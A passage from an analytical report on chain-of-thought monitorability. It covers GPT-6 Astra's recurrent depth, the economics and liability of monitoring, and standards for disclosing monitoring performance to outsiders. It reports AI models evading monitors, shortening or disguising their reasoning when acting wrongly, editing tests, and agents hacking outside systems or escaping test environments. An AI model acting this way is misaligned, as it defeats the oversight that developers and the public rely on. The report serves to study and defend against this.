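| Reinforcement learning | Monitorability held steady or rose, and control fell with further training | Control can rise |
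| Architecture | Not among the factors tested | Some changes improve reasoning without text |
| Model-generated data | Not among the factors tested | Control can rise |

The pretraining result agrees with OpenAI's December findings on the monitorability tax, but the reinforcement learning result differs from earlier findings. In March, OpenAI called the low control scores of 13 models good news because they suggested that models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from monitors. Six months later, Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning.

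Both findings could be correct, because the effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested the early gains in monitorability across several model families and subjects, and found that they depended strongly on the training data, including its diversity. Training mostly on maths problems may make reasoning more readable, while training on many supervised conversations with other agents may not. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points to faulty rewards as another cause. Developers can't assume that a good result from one training run will apply to the next.

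Outside evidence supports OpenAI's finding on perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected results showing a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without written reasoning. draganover also asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, one of the essay's checks covered 25 open models, and the trend would make hour-long tasks possible by 2027. Newer models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation can't show how much of the gain comes from perplexity itself.

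### Recurrent depth

A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, passes data through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. If a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, the data passes through 40 + 80 = 120 layers, but the developer stores the weights of only 60.

The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens, which a monitor that reads text can't detect. A continuous thought model can do much more computation without producing text. With 100 layers and 1,000 wordless steps, for example, it could do 100,000 layers of dependent computation.

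Researchers compare such designs by opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who measure the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. Repeated passes through a loop count the same as extra layers, so by this measure a looped network is no more worrying than an ordinary one of the same depth. But a looped network is much easier to deepen. If the developer in the example ran the middle layers 40 times instead of four, the depth would rise from 120 to 840 without adding any weights.

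### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. The news spread quickly, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposted a TechCrunch article about it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Greenblatt was more worried that developers would keep adding loops until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations.

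Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. That makes the most alarming scenario unlikely. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers that Astra probably has three or four loops, assuming that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. After the reply, several critics were less worried about Astra itself, but not about where the technique could lead.

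The reason monitorability fell so much is still disputed. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 position paper's first author, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct pressure on the chain of thought. As evidence, Korbak reported that across several generations of OpenAI's models, a model's control over its reasoning correlates strongly with its ability when it doesn't reason first. Taylor and colleagues found that the decline extends beyond OpenAI.

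Critics accept that capability explains much of the fall but think it leaves a large part unexplained. One of their arguments, according to Barlark, is that OpenAI included Astra when fitting the trend line in its plot of perplexity against reasoning without text, which makes Astra look normal. In the essay's fit to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another.

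The practical size of those numbers depends on how closely the earlier models followed the line. If they typically missed it by 1 percentage point, Astra would be about 7 points above it, and if they missed it by 5, Astra would be 33 points above it. Leaked test questions could also have raised some of Astra's scores.

A comparison at equal perplexity may even understate the role of the loops. If the loops also made Astra better at predicting text, that part of their effect would appear in the plot as ordinary capability.

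Critics also point out that monitoring worsened most in tests such as destructive actions and secret side tasks, where the reasoning could be evidence against the model. OpenAI itself found that Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it had information about the monitor. It could shorten its reasoning disproportionately when doing something forbidden. Greater ability makes this possible, but it doesn't explain why Astra does it without being told to. The cause could be the training data or an indirect effect of the rewards.

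OpenAI's position also includes causes other than capability. The supervised messages that Pachocki describes are part of training, and they put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Capability probably accounts for much of what Astra can do without writing its reasoning down, but it is a weaker explanation for the jump in control and for the shortened reasoning under observation.

### Evidence that would settle it

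The best test of the loops would be to train pairs of models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they reached the same perplexity. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning and monitorability tests. If they performed alike, the loops would affect monitorability only by making models more capable. If the looped model could do much more without writing out its reasoning, the architecture would be the cause. OpenAI could run this test on a series of smaller models, as it did when it compared model sizes in December 2025, and check whether the gap grows with size.

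Explaining the rise in control needs a different experiment. OpenAI could test copies of a model from different points in training, which it has saved or could save next time, to find when control rises and which tasks the model was practising at that point. It could then repeat a short stretch of training without the suspected tasks. To test the effect of pretraining data, it could train two small models, one with and one without discussion of chain-of-thought monitoring in its data.

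Other developers could help by publishing results for an ordinary Transformer with about the same perplexity as Astra. The similar gain in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 would support the capability explanation if Mythos has no loops, but outsiders don't know its design.

If something in Astra's training caused the extra loss, OpenAI may be able to remove it from the next run. If greater capability caused nearly all of it, every more capable model will be harder to read unless its developer counteracts the effect.

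### Keeping penalties off the reasoning

OpenAI says it has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning model. According to Pachocki, the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought mainly to avoid long-term pressure to supervise it. If customers could see the reasoning, they would complain about rude or embarrassing passages, and the developer would be tempted to train these away. A secondary reason was to make the model harder for competitors to copy.

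The Baker experiment is good evidence that breaking the rule can do harm. If OpenAI is right that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, Astra shows that following the rule isn't enough to keep reasoning readable.

A developer can also limit the indirect pressure that grading outputs puts on the reasoning. It could use separate model weights for the reasoning and the answer, so that habits learned in one don't spread to the other, or apply the reward for the answer only to the answer's own tokens. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that its two countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three settings while maintaining or improving task performance. This is encouraging for a developer who controls the training process, but an agent that mixes reasoning with messages has no clear boundary between the two.

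### Training models to reveal more

Two research teams published ways to make reasoning more informative in October 2026. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that differ in one added element, such as a medical finding, a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. They then used three methods, each separately, to train models to describe how that element affected the models' work.

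In the first method, the researchers privately guided a copy of the model to write reasoning that explained how it used the added element. They screened these texts and trained the original model to produce them without the guidance. The second method used reinforcement learning, with language models judging the reasoning and the answer separately. In the third, the model wrote its own reasoning and learned from a guided copy's feedback on it.

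All three generally improved the scores on 12 tasks that the researchers had not used for training. But Fu and colleagues also showed that the usual score can flatter a model. Recall the billing agent that edits the test in 60 of 100 sessions with a deadline and 20 of 100 without one. At least 40 of the 60 edits are due to the deadline. If the monitor blames the deadline for 30 edits, all 30 could be among those 40, which gives a recall of 75%. But 20 of the 30 could be edits that the agent would have made anyway, leaving only 10 out of 40, or 25%. In general, with R as the share of edits due to the deadline and T as the share that the monitor attributes to it, the true figure lies between

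max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) and min(1, T / R).

OpenAI's adjusted rate is the upper limit. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits independently in October.

The two limits can move in opposite directions. If the agent started editing the test in 24 of 100 ordinary sessions instead of 20, the upper limit would rise from 75% to 83% and the lower limit would fall from 25% to 17%, even though the monitor had not improved. In one test of a four-billion-parameter model, Fu and colleagues found that training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and reduced the score based on the lower limit by 6.22. A developer who uses such a recipe should therefore report both scores.

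Bakker and Anwar reward reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's own output, which means that reading the reasoning makes the output easier to predict. Their training uses no monitor or labels. If the billing agent cheats in half of its sessions, reasoning that always reveals whether it cheats carries one bit of information about that choice, while reasoning that reads the same either way carries none.

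This improved monitorability in all three models that had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It might therefore repair a model after an accident such as OpenAI's, provided the developer notices the accident.

However, reasoning can predict an output without revealing misbehaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that monitoring requires some shared information between reasoning and output, but that this isn't sufficient. If the billing agent writes "I will update the expected total to 107.49", its reasoning predicts the edit perfectly but omits that the agent knows the edit is wrong. Astra's habit of describing cheats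 as tidying would satisfy this kind of reward equally well.

Both recipes also put training pressure on the chain of thought, which developers have good reason to avoid. Rewarding disclosure is safer than punishing bad thoughts, because the agent gains nothing by leaving out what it is rewarded for disclosing. But it could learn to disclose only the kinds of influence that training covers. It is also unknown whether the effect would survive a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, or whether the recipes would work on a model as capable as Astra. For now, they are worth testing on a copy of a model, with kinds of misbehaviour that the training did not include.

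### Limits on design

A developer could cap opaque serial depth before training begins. Unlike faithfulness, depth can be calculated from the model's design, so someone with access to the design could check the rule fairly easily. The cap would block the change that worries critics most, a move from a few loops to hundreds or to reasoning entirely in activations. But it would have done little about the present decline. If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra.

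Limiting improvements in perplexity would address more of the problem but sacrifice much more usefulness, because better prediction is a large part of what makes each new model more useful. Barlark summarises the essay as arguing that stopping the growth of silent reasoning probably requires stopping improvements in perplexity, and that even this might not be enough, since architecture can also increase silent reasoning. Choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length is a milder version of the same limit.

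OpenAI has made a looser commitment in Astra's system card. It says it won't accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and hopes to improve it partly by training monitors with direct access to a network's activations.

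## Why a developer would instrument its own systems

Developers have quite different incentives for monitoring a current model and for capping the depth of the next one, although people often discuss both as ways of preserving monitorability. Monitoring takes some money and time, but it benefits the developer whether or not rivals do the same. A developer that caps depth, however, may give up savings that a rival keeps.

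Instrumentation is the logging, monitors and probes that a developer builds into its own systems. Using it to watch the reasoning a model already writes can be worth the cost even if nobody outside the company knows about it. A developer might also turn down a cheaper or more capable design because its reasoning would be harder to read, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what other developers will do.

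### What a developer gains from monitoring

A monitor helps a developer find faults in its training tasks. Suppose the billing agent can pass some practice tasks by editing a test. The monitor's alarms show which tasks need repair. Without them, the developer pays for computation that makes the agent better at cheating, and may find out only when customers complain. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job advertisement, mentions that the company uses its monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring an extremely important tool for studying how models apply their training to new situations. Neither source gives a figure for what monitoring saves.

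The monitor can be cheaper than the agent. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model. METR's later results suggest, however, that a monitor can't be too much weaker than the agent it reads.

Preventing security incidents may be worth more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face incident, gives some idea of how much an incident can disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The incident was only one reason for these measures. OpenAI had also found early signs that Astra might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety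 framework.

OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards included more than monitoring, so the tests don't show what monitoring alone would have prevented.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several similar incidents from this year involving developers other than OpenAI. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of another company's testing environment and hacked several businesses. Any large developer therefore has reason to think its own systems could cause a similar incident.

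The evidence on customers is weaker. OpenAI lets businesses receive alerts about Astra, which suggests that it expects some of them to care, but it hasn't shown that anyone bought more because of them. The benefit from insurers has been argued for but not demonstrated. An insurer could charge a developer less if the developer can show quickly what its agents did and how soon someone stopped them, but the same records might give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

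OpenAI had been running its monitor for internal coding agents for five months when it described the system in March, according to IT Brief UK. That timing is the best sign that monitoring can be worthwhile without publicity. OpenAI may have planned to publish all along, but it paid for those months of monitoring before it got any public credit.

### What monitoring costs

Computation is the only cost with a clear figure. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. The percentage applies only to those models, not to all of OpenAI's computing. In TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson explains that the figure reflects internal research, so it doesn't show what monitoring would add to a customer's bill.

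If monitoring uses 20% as much computation as the models it monitors, a year of monitoring uses as much as the models do in about ten weeks. Avoiding one two-week halt a year would therefore not cover the expense if idle computers were the only loss. The larger savings would have to come from preventing product delays and damage, which are much harder to estimate.

Delay is another drawback. In mid-August, a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still waiting to meet the new standards. Much of that wait was for stronger isolation, which a developer would need even without monitors.

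False alarms have been a modest burden so far. OpenAI's internal coding monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day. But false alarms can cost more now that a severe alert can pause work after 30 minutes. Stopping a $50,000-an-hour training run for four hours by mistake could cost the developer $200,000.

Stored reasoning can also help someone sue the developer. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial from August, treats agent logs as evidence that a company may have to preserve and hand over. It points out that decisions about what to log and how long to keep it determine, years in advance, what can be learned from the record. An alert that nobody acted on would be especially awkward because it would show that the company had been warned. But logs could also clear a developer, for example by showing that a customer told the agent to do the damage. According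 to the tutorial, no court order had yet directly tested how to authenticate an agent's log.

Rivals might also want the records, because written reasoning is useful for distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's output. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying reasoning steps in this way. However, a company can monitor reasoning internally without showing it to customers, so keeping the records adds to the risk only if someone steals or leaks them.

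### What an opaque design offers

An opaque design moves reasoning from the text into the activations. Recurrent depth does this only slightly when a model uses few loops. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50–90% less computation. Many businesses complain about their AI bills, so even part of such a saving in computation could win customers. Kahn gives no figure for Astra's saving.

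The design may also make a model harder to distil, since it leaves less text to copy. This matters less to a developer that already hides the raw reasoning.

Some savings don't require the same sacrifice. Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, in which a model keeps its instructions and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of the tokens in between. Kahn says this can destroy part of the chain of thought, but the surrounding software could presumably save the discarded tokens for a monitor, which it can't do with reasoning that never became text.

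A developer that forgoes an opaque design keeps its monitors useful and makes incidents easier to investigate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what happened at Hugging Face. Others benefit too, including the companies an agent might attack, but the developer is the one that gives up whatever the opaque design would have offered.

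In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each might stop doing so for fear of losing to competitors. They think the choice between voluntary agreements, national policy and international agreements depends on the monitorability tax, which they define more broadly than OpenAI does, as the developer's overall cost compared with the benefit to society.

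### The two choices in numbers

Suppose one of two rival developers would spend 2 on monitoring and save 3 as a result, whatever the other does. It would come out ahead by 1, so it adopts monitoring.

A developer that forgoes an opaque design gains 2. It loses 1 if its rival does the same, because both give up some efficiency but neither falls behind, and 4 if the rival builds the design and takes customers.

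| Developer's choice | Net result if the rival forgoes the opaque design | Net result if the rival builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a monitor | +1 | +1 |
| Forgo the opaque design, benefit of 2 | +1 | −2 |
| Forgo the opaque design, benefit of 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

If p is the probability that the rival forgoes the design, the developer's expected result from doing the same with a benefit of 2 is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2.

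This is positive only when p is above 2/3, so the developer has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also forgo the design. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both developers forgo the design, neither gains by building it, and if both have built it, neither gains by giving it up alone.

The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will forgo the design. Suppose there are four, each independently 90% likely to forgo it, and a single holdout is enough to cause the full loss of 4. The chance that all four forgo it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the probability the developer needs.

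If the benefit of forgoing the opaque design falls to 0.5, the developer loses by forgoing it, even when it is certain that its rival will forgo it too. Only a rule, or liability that makes the design more expensive, would then change its choice. With an expected legal cost of 1 for using the design, the developer would forgo it if it were more than 83% sure that its rival would do the same. With a legal cost above 3.5, it would forgo the design whatever its rival did. A smaller legal cost may be enough when the law applies to both developers, because each then has more reason to trust that the other will forgo the design.

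The choices also affect each other. If an opaque design reduced what monitoring saves from 3 to 1.5, monitoring would save less than its cost of 2, and the developer might switch it off. A readable design is therefore valuable partly because it makes monitoring worthwhile. If models become harder to monitor for other reasons, such as greater capability, developers lose less by choosing an opaque design.

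The benefit could also grow, since a more capable agent can do more damage. For this reason, Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improving AI at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible development quite soon.

### The reaction to GPT-6 Astra

The reports about recurrent depth in early September 2026 drew immediate criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if they were true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Wildeford called the technique "potentially reckless". Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a risk assessment. But Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) describes fans delighted by how much Astra could do with little help. Criticism gives a developer more reason to forgo an opaque design, but when customers are enthusiastic,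 doing so means giving up more revenue.

Pachocki responded that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". This is a sensible worry in an assurance game. Suppose a rival had thought OpenAI 80% likely to keep its reasoning readable. In the example, forgoing an opaque design would be worth 0.4 to the rival. If the news lowered its estimate to 40%, forgoing the design would be worth −0.8, and the rival would start building one even if the news was wrong.

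A public statement that Astra's depth is limited could restore some of that confidence, but rivals couldn't check it, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in calming its critics. Some rivals may already have been considering the technique. Forkast, a weak second-hand source, cites a report in The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar designs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked for an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

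Both sides of the dispute valued readable reasoning. TNW points out that they came from groups that had written the 2025 position paper together. Their shared concern didn't prevent the decline, which fits a coordination problem better than a disagreement about aims.

OpenAI announced the release on 3 September despite the criticism. According to Gizmodo, it justified the decision by saying that Astra had been less likely than earlier models to try to get round cybersecurity restrictions. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. About 24 hours after that, OpenAI said it was giving access to selected organisations and that all paying subscribers would follow within days, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

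In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. That seems right, but Astra doesn't clearly show whether a developer would forgo an opaque design. The criticism came after the model was finished, when OpenAI would have had to hold back its best product. That is far more expensive than choosing a different design before training. OpenAI also attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater capability, and if it is right, using fewer loops would not have helped much.

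The prospect of criticism may also have influenced OpenAI before anyone outside the company knew about Astra. Its researchers say they limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, but outsiders can't tell whether they did so out of conviction or to protect OpenAI's reputation. The public reaction did not stop the release, though, or get OpenAI to define how much further decline it would accept.

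Criticism of one company also has less force when its competitors have the same problem. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's description of monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. A customer who left OpenAI over monitorability would have no obvious alternative.

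Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a contest between models becoming safer and models becoming harder to monitor, with nobody clearly responsible for the outcome. Carroll has called for shared limits on how far monitorability may fall. Pachocki wants developers' voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

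### Whether liability would change the choice

Courts could make opaque designs more expensive even if lawmakers do nothing. Writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan argues that tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm, will largely govern the most advanced AI until stronger regulation arrives. The article defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for such claims.

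Lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a monitor costs $2 million a year and lowers the chance of a $300 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $3 million, so a developer that leaves it out looks negligent.

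Now suppose that forgoing an opaque design costs the developer $40 million in lost business and lowers the chance of the same accident by two percentage points. The expected saving is only $6 million, so under the formula a court would have no reason to object to the opaque design. Liability for negligence may therefore do more to encourage monitoring than to keep designs readable. The result reverses if the possible loss is $10 billion, because lowering the risk by two percentage points is then worth $200 million. But a company that couldn't pay $10 billion would have less reason to take the full loss into account.

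A claim about a defective product might lead to a similar calculation. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, influential guidance for US judges has favoured weighing a design's risks against its usefulness since 1998, instead of holding the manufacturer automatically liable. Someone harmed by an opaque model could argue that a readable design was a safer alternative, and the developer would respond by pointing to the cost of that design. The court would first have to accept that the model is a product.

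Opacity also makes it harder to establish what went wrong. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that gains in capability can't come at the expense of the ability to examine AI systems. In the Hugging Face incident, records of commands could show that agents broke in, but the agents' written reasoning helped METR work out why. Without that explanation, a court would find it harder to decide whether OpenAI had given careless instructions, built a bad test or missed a deeper fault in the model. A developer could then escape liability because its model was opaque, which would reward developers for leaving their models opaque.

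Current laws only partly address this. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents, but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. The Stack notes that the EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but a log of actions might satisfy that requirement without containing any reasoning.

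Requiring developers to keep all of a model's written reasoning would help investigators, but it would also make opaque designs slightly more attractive, because a developer whose model writes little would have less to store and less to hand over in court. Lawmakers could counter this by letting courts presume fault when a developer chose a design that leaves no readable record.

### Who makes the decision inside a company

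The payoff example treats a developer as one person doing one calculation. By that logic, OpenAI should have been monitoring the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, because it already had suitable monitors. But it had concentrated them on the work it thought was riskiest. A developer can therefore leave a worthwhile monitor switched off because someone has misjudged the danger.

The people who bear the burden of monitoring may also not be the ones who benefit. Suppose a research team loses 2 units of value to delays and computing time, while monitoring saves the company 3, of which 1 goes to the team and 2 go to the security and legal departments. The team will resist the monitor even though it is good for the company. A company-wide requirement, such as the one OpenAI introduced after the incident, takes the decision away from the team.

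Staff also disagree about whether readable chains of thought are worth protecting. During the argument over Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that they had always been too fragile to rely on for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that expecting them to break eventually is no reason to break them while they are still useful and nothing can replace them. Korbak wanted the leading developers to commit jointly to never training an unmonitorable model. A company's choice can change if people with one of these views gain influence, even if its competitors have done nothing new.

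A developer may also give up readable reasoning without ever deciding to. It can add loops one at a time, and if each saves a little computation and seems to do little harm, it could end up with a design it would have rejected at the start. OpenAI apparently did not choose to give Astra greater control over its reasoning either, since the company was still looking for the cause after the release. To make the choice deliberately, a developer has to set a limit in advance and measure against it.

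Finally, people in these companies weigh more than profit and market share. OpenAI paused its training in August although no rival had publicly promised to do the same, and Pachocki writes that it will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. Fear of another expensive incident could explain part of this. But Pachocki also says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that this doesn't make it right for the field as a whole to greatly accelerate such research. Under that kind of pressure, a company can sustain a two-week pause much more easily than it can permanently give up a design that rivals are free to use.

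## Showing outsiders that monitoring works without giving away secrets

Rivals, customers and regulators usually can't see what a developer's monitors read or how often they fail. In the payoff example, a developer forgoes an opaque design only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. The rival's assurances are weak evidence of this. Letting outsiders inspect the systems would provide much better evidence, but it would expose information that competitors and attackers could use.

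### What an outsider needs to see

Suppose the billing agent's developer tells customers that its monitor catches 80% of test tampering. To rely on this figure, a customer would need to know how the developer determined which sessions contained tampering, and whether the tested monitor and cut-off match the ones in daily use. The customer would also need to know which sessions the monitor covers and who acts on its alarms. The figure may not hold for the agent's next version if it no longer has to write out its reasoning.

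A developer can answer many of these questions with summary figures, but the evidence behind the figures is more sensitive.

| Evidence | What an outsider could check | How someone could misuse it | Who could see it fairly safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rates, false positive rates and coverage | How well the monitoring works overall | Detailed results could point attackers to weak spots | Anyone, if the figures are not too detailed |
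| Raw reasoning | Whether people can read it and whether a monitor can use it | To train a rival model, or to extract dangerous information that the answer left out | Vetted assessors, governments and accredited researchers |
| Architecture | Whether the model needs to write out long reasoning | To copy a more efficient design | The same groups, with stricter controls |
| The monitor's instructions, cut-offs and known gaps | Whether the tested monitor is the one in use | To stay just below the level that raises an alarm | Assessors on the developer's premises |

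The restrictions on raw reasoning and architecture follow Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which recommends access only for qualified third parties.

A developer can describe a monitor in outline without giving away the details an attacker would want. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates further, automated investigation and a human response. The list doesn't include the examples used to train the probes or the score that triggers an alarm.

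Developers may also be able to reduce the secret part of an architecture to one number. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research have proposed that developers report opaque serial depth and that outsiders verify it. An assessor could examine the design in private, calculate the depth and publish only that it is, say, 1.8 times that of GPT-4. This could have settled part of the dispute over Astra, where outsiders had only Pachocki's word that the depth was within a factor of two. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that the risk of accidental leaks is high.

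Assessors can be hacked too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that holds secrets from several competing developers is an obvious target, so there is good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developers' own machines.

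### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman propose a standard set of disclosures, updating a July 2026 version by Davies and Oliver Guest to account for Astra's release. The proposal treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator that developers would report every quarter or with every new model. If several indicators get worse together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

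| Condition | What the developer would disclose | Score out of 25 | Current disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so | Raw reasoning and relevant architectural details, to qualified outsiders | 22 for reasoning, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility rating from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial |
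| The reasoning reflects the computation | Results from a set of faithfulness tests | 19 or 20 for each test | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it | 19 | Partial |
| Reading the reasoning helps | Results with actions only, reasoning only and both | 16 | Full |

The order of the chain matters because, if a developer moved most of a model's reasoning into its activations, the little remaining text could still be rated perfectly legible. The first indicator would reveal the change if outsiders could check the architecture.

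The scores come from a comparison of 21 possible disclosures. Each received 1 to 5 points on five criteria: how informative it is, how ready the measurement method is, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily the developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to it. This scoring favours disclosures that developers can realistically publish. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored 5 for informativeness, because it is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but only 1 for verifiability and 12 in total. Real incidents in which a model got past a monitor scored 18 in total, one point below the detection rate in tests, because the methods for measuring them are less developed.

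Small differences in these scores mean little. The scale defines only its lowest and highest values. One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers then commented on the results. Adding the scores together also allows a convenient measure to rank as high as a more informative one. The length and coverage of the reasoning tied with legibility at 18 points, despite scoring 3 for informativeness against legibility's 5. Davies and Bearman broke that tie in favour of the more direct measure.

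Their audit covers system cards and published research up to mid-October. They conclude that the full set of five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. That is true only if partial disclosures count, since they give full marks for just one indicator. For that indicator, the three developers used different tasks and measures, so a customer couldn't use the results to rank them.

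The five indicators also don't measure whether the monitor runs on all relevant traffic, which Davies and Bearman treat as outside their scope. OpenAI could have reported excellent figures on all five and still missed the attack on Hugging Face, because its monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to it. Any standard disclosure should therefore include coverage, broken down into customer use, internal use, training and evaluations.

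### What a developer's own figures leave out

Most published results on monitorability come from developers' private evaluations. Outsiders who can't see the raw reasoning can't repeat these evaluations, and the choice of what to report can mislead even when every number is correct.

Suppose a monitor really catches 80% of bad sessions. The developer tests it on five sets of 100 sessions, and chance moves each result up or down by about 4 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the best result, the published figure will average about 85%. A developer could also report results for a new, expensive monitor while using a cheaper one on most of the traffic. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any important difference between the tested monitor and the one in use.

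A true statement can also leave out the developer's own doubts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example that concerns the speed of research rather than monitoring. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but in the internal version it conceded that the speed-up could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

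Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that someone could clearly verify or falsify, and that researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk. If the evidence stays private, the public has to trust an assessor's judgement, and other researchers can't use that evidence to develop better standards.

More precise claims would help developers show that their monitoring works. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. "We monitor our agents closely" is too vague to test. For the billing agent, a testable claim might be that during November the production monitor read at least 99.5% of sessions within 30 minutes and caught at least 80% of 500 staged cases of test tampering. An assessor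 who found that it had read 97% of sessions could report that the claim was false without publishing any transcripts.

### The ways in

Outsiders can already inspect some developers' systems, but on very different terms.

| Arrangement | Access | What the outsiders can publish | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers, February–March 2026 | Internal models, including raw reasoning | A joint risk report | Redacted material, with a note where it mattered to the conclusions |
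| METR at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Certain sensitive information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw reasoning and selected evaluations | Their own report, including the limits on their work | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
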